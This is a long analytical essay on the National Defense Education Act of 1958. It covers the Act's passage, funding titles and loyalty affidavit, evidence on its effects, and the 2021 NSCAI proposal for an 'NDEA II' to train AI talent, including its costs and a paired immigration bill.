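# The National Defense Education Act of 1958 as a model for an AI talent law

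## What the 1958 Act contained and how it passed

The National Defense Education Act of 1958 (NDEA) put federal money into student loans, school laboratories, graduate fellowships, aptitude testing and foreign languages. President Dwight Eisenhower signed it on September 2, 1958, eleven months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The federal government had paid for education before, through the land-grant colleges of 1862, vocational training during the First World War and the GI Bill for veterans, but it had left the general support of schools to states and towns. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a temporary federal commission, asked Congress for a second act modeled on the first, "NDEA II", to train AI talent in competition with China. Much of what the 1958 law paid for had little to do with weapons or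 even with science.

### How the bill passed

When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on October 4, 1957, bills for federal aid to schools had been failing in Congress since the 1940s. Their backers wanted money for teachers' salaries and for new buildings, because the postwar baby boom had filled the old ones. Stewart McClure, chief clerk of the Senate committee that handled education, recalled in an oral history for the Senate Historical Office that the Senate would pass such a bill by two to one and the House would then block it. He blamed the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose three Rs, he said, were "Reds, race, and religion."

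McClure was a partisan who liked a memorable phrase, but other accounts describe the same obstacles. Race became an obstacle through the Powell Amendment, an anti-discrimination rider that Representative Adam Clayton Powell of New York offered to education bills and that southern members would not vote for. Religion meant the dispute over whether Catholic schools would get some of the money. "Reds" meant the fear that federal money would bring federal control of what teachers taught. The objections overlapped. O. L. Davis, who came to Washington in the summer of 1958 to work for an association of curriculum specialists, recalls in *The NDEA and American Education* (2011) that southerners who spoke against "federal aid" were also defending their racially segregated schools.

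Two Alabama Democrats got around all this: Lister Hill, who chaired McClure's committee in the Senate, and Carl Elliott, who chaired the education subcommittee in the House. Hill was in Europe when Sputnik was launched, and McClure left him a memorandum arguing that the satellite was the opportunity they had been waiting for. The staff then spent several weeks collecting proposals from scientific societies, engineers and language teachers. Elliott's staff joined the effort, and the two offices drafted the essentials of a bill in Montgomery. At the hearings, Hill's staff put forward eminent scientists. McClure remembered that if an opponent warned of socialism, they could cite Edward Teller and his work on the hydrogen bomb.

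The Eisenhower administration had its own plan, which Elliot Richardson, the official in charge of legislation at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, handled for the president. In a review of *More Than Science and Sputnik*, Wayne Urban's 2010 history of the Act, Kathleen Murphey describes the result as the work of two liberal Democrats and two moderate Republicans who had different goals but could agree on one bill. In its July 1958 report, the House Committee on Education and Labor said the bill included all of the department's corresponding proposals from that year, and that the committee had added student loans and research on educational television and film. Voteview, a database of congressional roll calls, counts a yes on opening the House debate as a vote for the president's position.

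Sputnik explains the Act's timing better than its contents, because many of the ideas were older. McClure said that his committee had touched on Soviet scientific training in hearings well before 1957. Ponte (2016), in *The First Line of Defense*, treats the Act as the end of a process in which educators and officials had been tying colleges to national defense since about 1939.

Leaders of the National Education Association (NEA), the main teachers' organization, preferred the Murray-Metcalf bill, which would have paid for salaries and school construction in general. Congress had never agreed to that kind of aid, but there were precedents for the limited-purpose loans and grants in the Hill-Elliott bill. According to Davis, delegates at the NEA's 1958 convention voted to support the Hill-Elliott bill despite their leaders' pleas. The Murray-Metcalf bill never reached the floor of either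 house.

Accounts differ on who put "National Defense" in the name. McClure claimed to have invented "that God-awful title" because nobody could attack it. Ralph Yarborough, a former senator from Texas, told Davis that he had suggested the words because "no one will oppose national defense." The U.S. Capitol Visitor Center credits McClure with the idea of promoting the bill as a defense measure, and Hill and Elliott with renaming it. All three accounts give the same motive. A parallel Senate bill, the *Educational Development Act of 1958*, offered scholarships, counseling, science teaching and languages without mentioning defense in its name, so the programs did not require the label.

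The last big fight was over scholarships. H.R. 13247, which Elliott introduced on July 1, 1958, listed "National Defense Scholarships" first among its spending programs. It provided $17.5 million a year for new awards averaging $750, enough for about 23,000 students in each year's class. Winners could study any subject. Opponents in the House denounced the scholarships as wasteful and socialist, and they were cut from the bill. McClure called this a clever ploy by Elliott, who had narrowed the argument to one issue, lost it, and watched the other titles pass almost unread. That may give Elliott too much credit. His committee's report had called the scholarships "a major incentive to able students", which suggests the committee wanted them to pass. In exchange, students got easier loan terms than the committee had proposed, with no interest during college. The Senate agreed to the compromise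 on August 22 by 66 to 15, and the House the next day by 212 to 85.

### What each title paid for

The Act has ten titles, or numbered main parts. Most include an authorization, which permits spending up to a stated sum. Congress must provide the money through a separate act, called an appropriation.

| Title | Purpose | Authorization, fiscal years 1959 to 1962 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Findings, definitions, ban on federal control | None |
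| II | Loans to college students | $295 million, plus $25 million for loans to colleges |
| III | Equipment and supervisors for science, mathematics and modern languages | $300 million |
| IV | National Defense Fellowships | No fixed sum |
| V | Testing, guidance and counseling | $88 million |
| VI | Foreign languages and area studies | Up to $61 million |
| VII | Research on television, radio and film in teaching | $18 million |
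| VIII | Vocational training for technicians | $60 million |
| IX | Science Information Service | No fixed sum |
| X | Administration, state statistics, loyalty provisions | No fixed sum |

Section 102, in Title I, addressed the fear of federal control by barring federal officers from exercising "any direction, supervision, or control over the curriculum" of a school or college, or over its administration or staff. A state that wanted money for equipment or testing wrote its own plan, and the U.S. Commissioner of Education had to approve any plan that met the conditions in the statute. A state that disagreed with the Commissioner's decision could go to federal court. Washington could influence schools only through what it chose to fund. For example, it would pay half the price of a high school's physics laboratory but could not require the school to teach physics.

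Colleges made the National Defense Student Loans of Title II. The government supplied up to nine-tenths of the capital for a loan fund at each participating college, to a limit of $250,000 a year, and the college put in the rest, borrowing it from the government if it had to. The college chose the borrowers, who had to need the money and study full time. It was to give special consideration to good students who wanted to become schoolteachers, and to students strong in science, mathematics, engineering or a modern language. But it also had to keep the loans reasonably available to every eligible student in need, so a history major could borrow too.

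Although the Act was named for defense, the only job that earned a borrower any loan forgiveness was teaching in a public school. A student who borrowed the yearly maximum of $1,000 for four years still owed $4,000 when repayment began, a year after leaving college, because the 3 percent interest started only then. Ten equal payments, one at the end of each year, came to about $469 each, or $4,689 in all, including $689 in interest. Each full year of teaching canceled 10 percent of what the borrower owed on the first day of service, here $400, together with the interest on it, up to half the loan. A graduate who went straight into public school teaching and stayed five years had $2,000 canceled and repaid roughly $2,345 in total. An engineer who worked on missiles owed the full amount, and military service only postponed payment, without interest, for up to three years.

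Title III paid half the cost of laboratory and other special equipment in public schools, including films and printed materials other than textbooks, and half the cost of minor remodeling to house it. To favor poorer states, Congress set each state's share in proportion to its school-age population multiplied by an "allotment ratio". The ratio was calculated by taking the state's income per child as a percentage of the national figure, halving it, and subtracting the result from 100 percent. A state with average income had a ratio of 50 percent, and a state with 80 percent of the average had a ratio of 60 percent. The ratio could not fall below 33⅓ percent or rise above 66⅔ percent, so the poorest states could get at most twice as much per child as the richest, and they still had to match every dollar. As a compromise on religion, private schools could not receive grants but could borrow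 for the same equipment from a reserve of 12 percent of the equipment money.

Title III gave states another $5 million a year to supervise the three subjects and run their state plans. The House committee had found that only two states had full-time supervisors in foreign languages, and only 60 high schools in the country had electronic equipment for language drill.

The National Defense Fellowships of Title IV supported graduate students for up to three years each, with 1,000 new fellows in the first year and 1,500 in each of the next three. Their main purpose was to produce college teachers. The committee expected college enrollment to double by 1970, while the share of new college teachers with a doctorate had dropped from 31 percent to 23 percent in three years. A fellow received $2,000 in the first year, $2,200 in the second and $2,400 in the third, plus $400 a year for each dependent,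 and the university could collect up to $2,500 a year for each fellow. Only new or expanded programs qualified, and the Commissioner had to find that each one would help spread graduate training more widely across the country. The statute did not specify fields of study, and Davis's first doctoral student at Kent State, who held one of these fellowships, went on to work on language development and the teaching of English.

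Title V paid for tests to identify talented secondary school pupils and for counselors to encourage them to go to college. The federal government covered the full cost in the first year and half afterward. Title V also funded university training for counselors, with a stipend of $75 a week. The committee believed that about half of all high-ability students ended their education before reaching the level they were capable of. It estimated that there were the equivalent of 11,000 full-time counselors and that public high schools needed 15,000 more.

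Title VI funded two programs. One paid up to half the cost of university centers for languages that the government, business or education needed and few Americans could study, along with the history, politics and economics of the places where people spoke them. The committee's examples included Chinese, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili. Advanced students could get stipends if they were likely to go into college teaching or other public service. The centers lasted, and Ponte studied Uzbek on a grant descended from this title during the American war in Afghanistan. The other program ran institutes for language teachers in ordinary schools. Davis has doubts about it because high schools mostly taught Spanish and French, so the institutes could strengthen only those languages, while the defense argument was for Russian and Chinese.

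Among the smaller titles, Title VIII funded vocational training for technicians below college level. It was the only program whose money Congress restricted to training in fields "necessary for the national defense". Title IX had the National Science Foundation set up a service to index, abstract and translate scientific papers, and Title X offered each state up to $50,000 a year, on a matching basis, to improve its education statistics.

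### The billion dollars

Writers often describe the NDEA as a billion-dollar law. Its fixed authorizations for fiscal 1959 to 1962 come to about $822 million, or $847 million with the loans to colleges. The Act states no total for the fellowships, but a fellow without dependents cost at most $14,100 over three years, with $6,600 in stipends and up to $7,500 in payments to the university. By that estimate, 5,500 fellows add about $78 million, some of it spent after 1962, and bring the total to $925 million. State statistics, the Science Information Service, administration, and the continuing loans that Congress allowed until 1966 for students already in the program account for the rest of the billion.

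Estimates from the time are in the same range. The House committee put its own version, which included scholarships, at $840 million over four years and another $230 million over the next three. Germaine Krettek's *A Report from Washington*, a September 1958 bulletin for college librarians, put the final law at $887 million over four years.

Congress authorized a billion dollars over several years but provided far less at the start. Just before adjourning in August 1958, it appropriated $40 million, less than a quarter of the $177 million in fixed sums it had authorized for the first year. Student loans received $6 million of an authorized $47.5 million. Krettek estimated that this would cover about 11,000 loans averaging $600, whereas the House committee had expected some 83,000 borrowers in the first year. The counselor institutes received $2 million of an authorized $6.25 million, and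 research on television and film received $500,000 of an authorized $3 million.

### The affidavit and the later amendments

Section 1001(f), in Title X, required every individual who took a payment or a loan under the Act to swear an oath of allegiance to the United States and sign a disclaimer affidavit. The affidavit was a sworn statement that the signer did not believe in overthrowing the government by force or other illegal means and did not belong to or support any organization that did. According to McClure, a Republican staff member suggested the clause late in the committee's work to impress Senator Barry Goldwater, and Hill accepted it, expecting to "get rid of it later," but it stayed because the House liked it.

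Colleges objected that the provisions singled out students and violated free inquiry. The affidavit was harder to defend than the oath because it concerned students' beliefs, while the oath required only a promise. Maher (2016), in *Divided by Loyalty*, counts 32 colleges and universities that refused to join the loan program or left it between 1958 and 1962, including Bennington and Oberlin. Oberlin returned $68,146 to the federal government. The 32 were few compared with the more than 1,700 institutions that had answered a federal survey on student aid, but McClure remembered Harvard, Yale and Columbia among the protesters, and the protest drew press attention. Maher argues that the dispute split the Act's supporters, dividing progressives who hoped for general aid to education from conservatives who had agreed to a short-term investment in defense.

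Senator John F. Kennedy took up the repeal effort in 1959. He pressed for a vote before he had counted his support, and the Senate sent his bill back to committee. The Senate voted for repeal in 1960, but the affidavit remained until October 1962, when Kennedy was president. As the JFK Library summarizes the 1962 law, it removed the affidavit but kept the oath, and it added a criminal penalty of up to $10,000 or five years in prison. It also let the Commissioner refuse or revoke a fellowship in the national interest. The same law removed a similar disclaimer from the National Science Foundation Act.

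In 1964 Congress extended the NDEA again and broadened the range of subjects it supported. States could now use Title III money to equip classrooms for history, civics, geography, English and reading as well as science, mathematics and modern languages. A new Title XI paid for institutes that gave further training to teachers of several of these subjects.

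## What historians and follow-up studies say it achieved

Congress applied the NDEA to every state at once, so researchers have no states without it to use for comparison. Historians have worked from the papers of the people who wrote the law, and government evaluators have looked at national trends and at the later careers of people who received its money. The histories suggest that the Act mattered more to colleges than to schools. Neither the histories nor the evaluations give a good estimate of how much would have happened without the Act.

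### The archival histories

For nearly thirty years the only book about the Act was Barbara Barksdale Clowse's *Brainpower for the Cold War* (1981). A review of Urban's later history describes it as a detailed account of the negotiations that got the law through Congress. *The Public Policy Roots of Women's Increasing College Degree Attainment* (Rose, 2016) cites Clowse as suggesting that lawmakers and journalists deliberately exaggerated the Soviet threat because they saw a chance to pass an education bill.

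Urban's 2010 book has more on the act's consequences. Urban read the papers of Hill, Elliott, Eisenhower and Richardson, and in a passage that Murphey quotes he called the result an "ideological history of the act". Such papers are good evidence of what the four men wanted and what they gave up to get it, but weaker evidence of what happened afterward in classrooms. Urban's conclusions about the act's effects are therefore a historian's informed judgments rather than measurements.

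Urban concluded that the Act changed higher education far more than secondary schools and did very little for school science and mathematics. Davis agrees on both points. He counts only two of the ten titles as aimed specifically at schools, and the one that paid for laboratories did not address the teaching in them. Universities got new doctoral programs, language centers and training institutes. The University of Alabama, where Urban worked, was a major beneficiary.

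Davis saw the counselor training program at Kent State grow with NDEA money, and he has no doubt that the Act increased the number and quality of school counselors. But he is severely skeptical that the training had lasting benefits. Principals gave new counselors heavy loads of student advising and class scheduling, which left them less time to find talented pupils and steer them toward science. Davis regrets that nobody did the follow-up research that could settle the question.

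Davis's doubts about the language institutes concern what schools could take on. Spanish and French were well established in high schools, partly because colleges had long accepted them for entrance, but Russian and Chinese were not. University programs in Russian grew with NDEA support, but Davis thinks the benefit reached only a few scattered schools.

Davis suspects that the Act's most lasting provision was its small, little-noticed grants for state education statistics. He writes that the money let state agencies hire trained staff and buy computers, so they could send Washington more reliable data. He sees this as groundwork for the much heavier reporting that later federal education laws required.

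Davis calls it folklore that the NDEA made American schools rigorous again, and traces part of this common belief to confusion with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research. The NSF, not the NDEA, paid for the best-known curriculum projects of the period, including the PSSC physics course, the SMSG mathematics program and the three BSCS biology courses. The two are easy to confuse because a school could use NDEA money to buy apparatus for a course that the NSF had paid scientists to write. Physics Today's *The impact of Sputnik on education* (2007), relaying a column from the newsletter Economic Principals, notes that some people saw the Act as curriculum reform. It also puts the cost at $10 billion, roughly ten times the actual sum.

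Critics have made a similar mistake by linking the Act to a decline in student achievement. Coulson (2011), in *A Teaching Moment on Sputnik*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, disputes President Obama's praise of the post-Sputnik effort because achievement fell after the Act passed. If Urban is right that the Act barely affected the teaching of school subjects, it is unlikely to have caused a decline either.

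For a talent law, the most important question is whether the NDEA drew more able young people into science and technology. Davis believes it did not and expects solid research to show this. That research is still to come, so his belief should count for less than his account of things he saw.

Robert Divine's *The Sputnik Challenge* (1993) bears on the size of the problem the Act addressed. According to *Eisenhower for Our Time*, Divine thought time had vindicated Eisenhower's refusal to take "hasty or extreme measures", but faulted him for failing to reassure the public. Yanek Mieczkowski, a later historian, doubts that there was much public panic. He argues that politicians and journalists generated the crisis, and that scientists and the defense industry saw it as a chance to get government money.

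The technical record supports Divine. The United States was not appreciably behind in missiles, and a deputy secretary of defense told Eisenhower that the army's Redstone rocket could have launched a satellite a year or more before Sputnik. The administration had chosen a new rocket, Vanguard, to avoid disrupting the military missile programs. A shortage of scientists therefore does not explain why the Soviet Union launched first. The army launched the first American satellite in January 1958, seven months before Eisenhower signed the NDEA, so the Act had nothing to do with the American recovery. *Knowledgeable Human Capital and Education in the Eisenhower Administration* describes the administration's work on scientific education and equal opportunity before October 1957. Some version of the NDEA's programs might have come without Sputnik, probably later and with less money.

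### Follow-up studies

In 2005 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that runs federally funded research centers, what the NDEA had done for the nation's scientific and technical capability, and especially for the supply of teachers. The institute's report, *The National Defense Education Act of 1958* (Flattau, Bracken and colleagues, 2005), used available data and historical texts to examine the four titles of the act that covered student loans, school equipment, fellowships and counseling. It concluded that these titles "contributed to general upward trends" while they were in force, and that they helped students from a wider range of incomes attend and finish college.

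The word "contributed" is careful because American education was already growing before 1958, for reasons outside the Act, and a rise during the program's years would be expected whether or not it worked. The finding on income has a clearer mechanism, since the loans went only to students who needed the money. To measure the effect, however, a researcher would need to know how many borrowers would otherwise have found the money elsewhere, gone to a cheaper college or stayed at home. Researchers might have been able to test Title III more precisely by comparing schools in states with different funding rates, since its formula gave the poorest states up to twice as much equipment money per child.

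The fellowships are easier to study because there is a list of people to trace. *Career Achievements of the NDEA (Title IV) Fellows of 1959-1973* (1977), a National Research Council report to the U.S. Office of Education, followed the careers of fellows from fifteen entering years. It examined whether they earned a PhD, joined a faculty and went on to advise other people's dissertations, criteria that fit the program's aim of producing college teachers. Fellows who advised dissertations extended the program's effect by training more PhDs. The report also examined the time from bachelor's degree to doctorate. Fellows who entered in 1973 had started only about four years before the report appeared. For recent graduates, the Council could use the plans they had when they finished the PhD as an early indicator of their probable careers.

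Career records of this sort can show whether the fellows became professors but not, by themselves, that the fellowship was the reason, because universities had already accepted these students for doctoral study.

Rose argues that the NDEA and the Higher Education Act of 1965 helped women overtake men as recipients of bachelor's degrees, an effect that the NDEA's sponsors hardly discussed. Many people attribute this change to feminism and to Title IX, the 1972 ban on sex discrimination in education (unrelated to the NDEA's own Title IX). Her evidence is two historical case studies, which are useful partly because she compares the laws with earlier student aid. A work-study program of the 1930s and early 1940s paid needy students no more than $20 a month, and 40 to 58 percent of those it helped were women. The GI Bill was far more generous but required military service, so nearly all its beneficiaries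 were men. The NDEA returned to aid open to both sexes, and on a larger scale.

Rose also addresses a simpler explanation, that more women went to college because more of them finished high school. Women had earned more high school diplomas than men since the late nineteenth century, yet men's college degrees shot up in the 1940s. The GI Bill can explain that gap between the sexes, but high school graduation cannot. The loan forgiveness for schoolteachers probably helped women too, since teaching was one of the few professions that employed them in large numbers. Rose notes that many Black families were more likely to invest in a daughter's college education than a son's, because a daughter's main alternative to teaching was domestic service.

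Hill and Elliott had both signed the 1956 Southern Manifesto against school desegregation. They kept the bill vague enough that it could promise aid without discrimination and still leave the South's segregated colleges alone. According to Rose, women benefited from this vagueness.

Her argument is convincing about how the loans could have helped women, but less convincing about how much they did. By her own account, women's degrees rose steadily through the 1950s while men's declined, so the rise began before any college made an NDEA loan. As the 1960s went on, women were also marrying later and expecting longer careers. Case studies do not separate the effects of these changes from those of the loans.

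### Selection effects

A selection effect is the error of crediting a program with success that its chosen recipients would have had anyway. Suppose 100 students win a fellowship and 84 of them finish a doctorate. If 80 would have finished without it, the fellowship produced four doctorates, no matter how low the completion rate is among graduate students in general.

A later defense fellowship shows why follow-up records can matter. Congress created the National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship in 1989 to support doctoral students in fields that interest the Department of Defense. In 2016 Senator John McCain listed it as wasteful because the department had spent $352 million on some 3,200 fellows who owed it no service. The department then asked the Institute for Defense Analyses for a review and had to admit that it kept no records of what the fellows had done since their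 awards.

Belanich, DeMaio and colleagues (2019), in *Review of National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship*, randomly sampled 360 of the roughly 1,950 people who won the fellowship between 2000 and 2009. Two researchers separately searched online for each person, using dissertations, professional profiles and university pages, and a third settled disagreements about careers. They found PhDs for 302 of the 360, a completion rate of at least 83 percent, since anyone they could not trace was counted as not finishing. The national ten-year rates were 55 percent in mathematics and the physical sciences and 64 percent in engineering.

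The gap of 20 to 29 points may partly reflect who was selected, since only about one in ten reviewed applicants won the fellowship. Evaluators of the NSF's graduate fellowship had a better comparison group, the runners-up who received an honorable mention.

| Group | Share completing a PhD |
|---|---|
| Defense fellows, 2000 to 2009 | At least 83 percent |
| NSF fellows | 82.7 percent |
| NSF runners-up | 77.9 percent |
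| All engineering doctoral students | 64 percent |
| All doctoral students in mathematics and physical sciences | 55 percent |

The runners-up did almost as well as the winners. Among NSF applicants, the award raised the graduation rate by something like five points, and most of the gap between winners and the national rate reflects the kind of student who comes close to winning. Even the five-point estimate is uncertain. The NSF's winners include all of its top-rated applicants, which makes the award look more effective than it is. But strong runners-up often find money elsewhere, so the comparison understates the value of having funding at all. Completion times follow a similar pattern, averaging 5.6 years for defense fellows, 5.95 for NSF fellows and 6.17 for NSF runners-up. Belanich and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the graduation rate comes from the award and how much from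 choosing talented people.

Money may matter more to students with fewer alternatives. A National Academies study of the NSF's fellowships for minority students, awarded from 1979 to 1981, compared winners in the second quality tier with applicants in the same tier who did not win. In engineering, mathematics and the physical sciences, 35.3 percent of the male winners finished a PhD, compared with 26.1 percent of the men without an award. For women, the figures were 38.5 and 12.5 percent. The groups were very small, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. But the comparison is fairer than one with the national average, because reviewers had given both groups similar ratings.

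The National Defense Fellowships of 1958 may have resembled this second case more than the first. They went only to new or expanded doctoral programs, and Davis recalls that they paid less than NSF fellowships. By contrast, 44 percent of the defense fellows of the 2000s attended MIT, Stanford, Berkeley or Harvard. A student at a new program in 1960 probably had fewer other offers, and the program might not have opened without federal payments. The modern figures show why a high completion rate proves little, but the five-point estimate can't be assumed to hold for 1959.

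The IDA review also found that 95 percent of the defense fellows whose careers the researchers could classify had worked in their field. Twenty-five percent had worked for the Defense Department and another 37 percent for the rest of the government, either directly or on contracts and grants. In computer science, however, about half had gone to private companies to do work with no direct connection to government needs, and about a quarter had not received a PhD, though the numbers in each field were small. Belanich and colleagues suggest that a doctorate may be worth less to a job-seeker in computer science than in chemistry or physics.

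### The enrollment argument

The largest claim for the NDEA is that it greatly increased college enrollment. A U.S. Senate history page, reproduced on Time.Graphics, gives 3.6 million college students in 1960 and 7.5 million in 1970, and attributes many of their degrees to NDEA loans. The NSCAI cited the same rise in 2021. The enrollment figures are, if anything, low, because the National Center for Education Statistics' *Total undergraduate fall enrollment in degree-granting postsecondary institutions* (2020) counts 7,368,644 undergraduates in the fall of 1970, excluding graduate students.

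The loans were too few to account for most of the increase in college enrollment. Physics Today's *NDEA extension* reported that Congress had raised the loan authorization in steps from $135 million a year to $195 million for fiscal 1968. If Congress appropriated all of that and colleges added their share of one dollar for every nine federal dollars, there was about $217 million to lend. At $600 a loan, the average that a college librarians' bulletin expected in 1958, that would have covered about 360,000 students. Enrollment rose by 3.9 million over the decade. Even if none of those borrowers would have attended college without a loan, they would make up about 9 percent of the rise.

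That estimate is rough. Repayments from earlier borrowers added to what colleges could lend, but the average loan had probably grown since 1958, particularly after Congress raised the limit for graduate students from $1,000 to $2,500 a year, and larger loans meant fewer borrowers. Some borrowers would certainly have gone to college anyway. A count of everyone who borrowed over the whole decade would be much higher, but it shouldn't be compared with a single year's enrollment, since most early borrowers had left by 1970. The Senate's "many" may still be a fair description of a few hundred thousand people.

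Much of the increase in college enrollment in the 1960s came from population growth. The first children of the postwar baby boom reached 18 in 1964, and the number of Americans aged 18 to 24 grew by about half between 1960 and 1970. If young people had gone to college at the same rate as in 1960, enrollment would still have risen to about 5.4 million, which would account for nearly half of the actual increase. Before the Act passed, the House committee had already forecast that enrollment would double.

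The rest of the rise came from a higher rate of attendance, which the NDEA was one of several influences on. Men could postpone military service by staying in college, a strong inducement once the Vietnam War escalated in 1965. The draft does not directly explain the attendance of women, who were 42 percent of undergraduates in 1970. Family incomes were also rising, and states were opening hundreds of community colleges where students could pay little and live at home. Many of the new students attended part time, as 28 percent of undergraduates did in 1970, and the NDEA had originally limited its loans to full-time students.

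The Higher Education Act of 1965 added federal grants for needy students and a government guarantee for loans from private lenders. It came too late to affect the first half of the 1960s. In the second half, it and the NDEA often helped the same kinds of student, and enrollment totals cannot show the effect of each law separately. The NDEA's loan program continued alongside the newer aid. Congress renamed it the National Direct Student Loan program in 1972 and the Perkins Loan program in 1986.

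## The 2021 proposal for a second Act

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defense authorization law for 2019 and asked its fifteen members how the United States should develop AI for national security. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, was vice chair. The other members included the head of Oracle, the head of Amazon's cloud business, and senior scientists from Microsoft and Google. These companies hire the kind of people the NSCAI wanted the government to train, so they stood to gain from a larger supply.

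The NSCAI's *Final Report* warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade. The commissioners thought people would matter more than machines, and in the summary of chapter 6, *Technical Talent in Government*, they predicted that the winner would be the side with "the best, most diverse and tech-savvy talent." Chapter 10 extended the argument from government agencies to the whole country and argued that the United States had to educate more experts and attract more from abroad.

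The proposal's main evidence of a shortage was two figures from Code.org, a group that campaigns for computer science teaching: more than 430,000 open computing jobs and only 71,000 new computer science graduates a year. The comparison overstates the gap, because many programmers have degrees in other subjects and some openings come from people moving between employers. The figures also cover computing in general, so they could reflect a shortage of web developers rather than AI researchers.

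### What NDEA II would contain

*The Talent Competition*, the NSCAI's blueprint for chapter 10, proposed that Congress pay for after-school and summer programs in AI and in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM). The NSCAI reasoned that the school day was too short, since elementary pupils got an average of 20 minutes of science and 60 minutes of mathematics. It also wanted money to recruit, keep and train schoolteachers, including some training in AI.

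The largest item was for universities. The NSF would create 25,000 undergraduate scholarships, 5,000 PhD fellowships and 500 postdoctoral posts over five years. Scholars and fellows would receive full tuition, room and board, plus a yearly stipend of $40,000 for undergraduates and $70,000 for graduate students. They could study any STEM subject, because few universities yet offered AI as a major.

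The NSCAI also asked the Department of Education to add statistics and computational thinking (solving problems with ideas from computer science) to student testing. It reasoned that schools teach what students need to pass exams. But states choose their own tests, and the NSCAI did not explain how the department would persuade them to change. In 1958, Congress also paid for testing but barred federal officials from any control over the curriculum.

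Separately from NDEA II, the NSCAI recommended that state legislatures require statistics in middle school and computer science principles in high school, but it attached no money to this request. At the time, 47 percent of high schools offered any computer science. The executive summary includes job retraining in NDEA II, but the blueprint has no program for it.

Little of the 2021 proposal was new. In 2001 an earlier national security commission proposed a National Security Science and Technology Education Act with reduced-interest loans (American Institute of Physics [AIP], 2001). The Association of American Universities called in *National Defense Education and Innovation* for a new initiative to be in place by 2008, the fiftieth anniversary of the NDEA. The NSCAI took its numbers of scholarships and fellowships from a 2019 task force of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.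 Segal's *Keeping Our Edge* summarizes the task force's proposal as "up to" 25,000 scholarships and 5,000 fellowships. The NSCAI turned these upper limits into targets and added the postdoctoral posts.

### The cost

The NSCAI estimated that the scholarships, fellowships and postdoctoral posts would cost $7.2 billion over five years. The stipends and the posts account for the full amount.

| Award | Number | Cost per person per year | Cost over five years |
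|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduate stipends | 25,000 | $40,000 | $5.00 billion |
| PhD stipends | 5,000 | $70,000 | $1.75 billion |
| Postdoctoral posts | 500 | $175,000 | $0.44 billion |
| Total | | | $7.19 billion |

That leaves nothing for the tuition, room and board the NSCAI promised in the same paragraph. At $20,000 a year, roughly the price for a state resident at a public university, these costs would add $3 billion for 30,000 students. Private universities would cost far more. The calculation also assumes every award runs for five years. If undergraduates finished in four and nobody took their places, the government would save $1 billion on stipends, but that would still not cover the tuition.

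The NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, an appendix to the report, lists a one-time $8.2 billion for all of NDEA II. The commissioners did not break down the extra $1 billion. It may have been meant for the after-school, summer and teacher programs, for which the blueprint gives no cost. If all of the extra money went to tuition instead, it would provide about $6,700 per student per year and leave nothing for the schools.

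The NSCAI described all its figures as "initial estimates", and Congress would have had to work out the real cost before passing a bill. The budget analysis *AI Commission Makes Bold Funding Recommendations* (Federal Budget IQ, 2021) added up more than $170 billion in requests across the NSCAI's report and called them "aspirational".

### The immigration bill

The NSCAI paired NDEA II with a National Security Immigration Act. Foreign students who earned a STEM doctorate at an accredited American university would get green cards and would not count against the yearly limits. They would need a job offer in their field and would have to pass a security check. The bill would also double employment-based green cards from 140,000 to 280,000 a year. Workers received fewer than half of the existing 140,000 because their family members counted toward the total. Two new visas would admit company founders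 and specialists in emerging technologies.

One reason to want both laws is that immigration could add trained people within months, while education takes years. A student who started a doctorate on an NDEA II fellowship in 2022 would probably have finished in 2027 or 2028, and a middle school pupil would have taken much longer to reach the job market. *AI Commission Immigrants Key to America's Tech Competitiveness*, an article from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, relays an estimate that green cards for STEM doctorates would come to about 10,000 a year. NDEA II would have supported an average of 1,000 new PhD fellows a year. Both figures overstate the gain, because many of the foreign graduates would have stayed on temporary visas anyway and some fellows would have earned a doctorate without the award.

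The other reason concerned China directly. The NSCAI's *Draft Final Report*, released in January 2021, argued that making it easier for Chinese researchers to stay would force the Chinese government either to lose more of them or to stop its citizens from going abroad. The draft cited a count of 2,800 Chinese participants in NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, from 2009 to 2018. About three-quarters of them were working outside China. The commissioners acknowledged that some visitors might take technology home, but they thought restricting immigration was "far too blunt a tool" and preferred measures aimed specifically at technology theft.

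The 1958 Act had no immigration program, though American rocketry already depended on immigrants. Wernher von Braun, whom the army had brought from Germany after the Second World War, led the team that built the rocket for the first American satellite. The National Academies have also recommended that Congress combine a law modeled on the NDEA with more green cards.

### How NDEA II compares with the 1958 Act

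The NSCAI said in the draft that NDEA II should mirror the first law "but with important distinctions", mainly a focus on digital skills and on school districts with few resources, though the proposal also differs from the 1958 law in other ways.

| | 1958 Act | NDEA II |
|---|---|---|
| Graduate fellowships | 5,500 over four years | 5,000 over five years |
| Graduate stipend | $2,000 in the first year, about $19,000 in 2021 prices | $70,000 a year |
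| Aid to undergraduates | Loans at 3 percent | Scholarships with a $40,000 stipend |
| Subjects for individual awards | Any, with preferences for some borrowers | STEM |
| Foreign languages | University centers and teacher institutes | None |
| Average yearly cost | About $250 million | $1.64 billion |
| Cost as a share of GDP | 0.048 percent | 0.007 percent |

The last row uses the 1959 and 2021 totals in FRED's *Gross Domestic Product (GDP); Total, Transactions*, a table from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and spreads the NSCAI's $8.2 billion over five years. As a share of GDP, NDEA II was about one-seventh the size of the original. To match it, the NSCAI would have had to request about $57 billion. Adjusting only for inflation makes the two look much closer, since a billion dollars in 1958 was worth about $9 billion in 2021. But share of GDP is a better measure of the country's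 effort, and by that measure the NSCAI asked for a modest program.

However, the 1958 figure is the amount Congress authorized. Congress first appropriated $40 million, about 0.008 percent of that year's GDP, which is close to the share the NSCAI requested.

NDEA II would also have supported fewer new graduate fellows a year than the NDEA did, in a country with almost twice as many people, but it would have paid each of them far more. The NSCAI set the stipend at $70,000 to persuade Americans to do research instead of going straight into industry, and cited work by the economist Richard Freeman and colleagues showing that higher NSF stipends attract more and better applicants. The large stipend addresses a problem in computer science, where about a quarter of the defense fellows sampled from the 2000s had not received a PhD.

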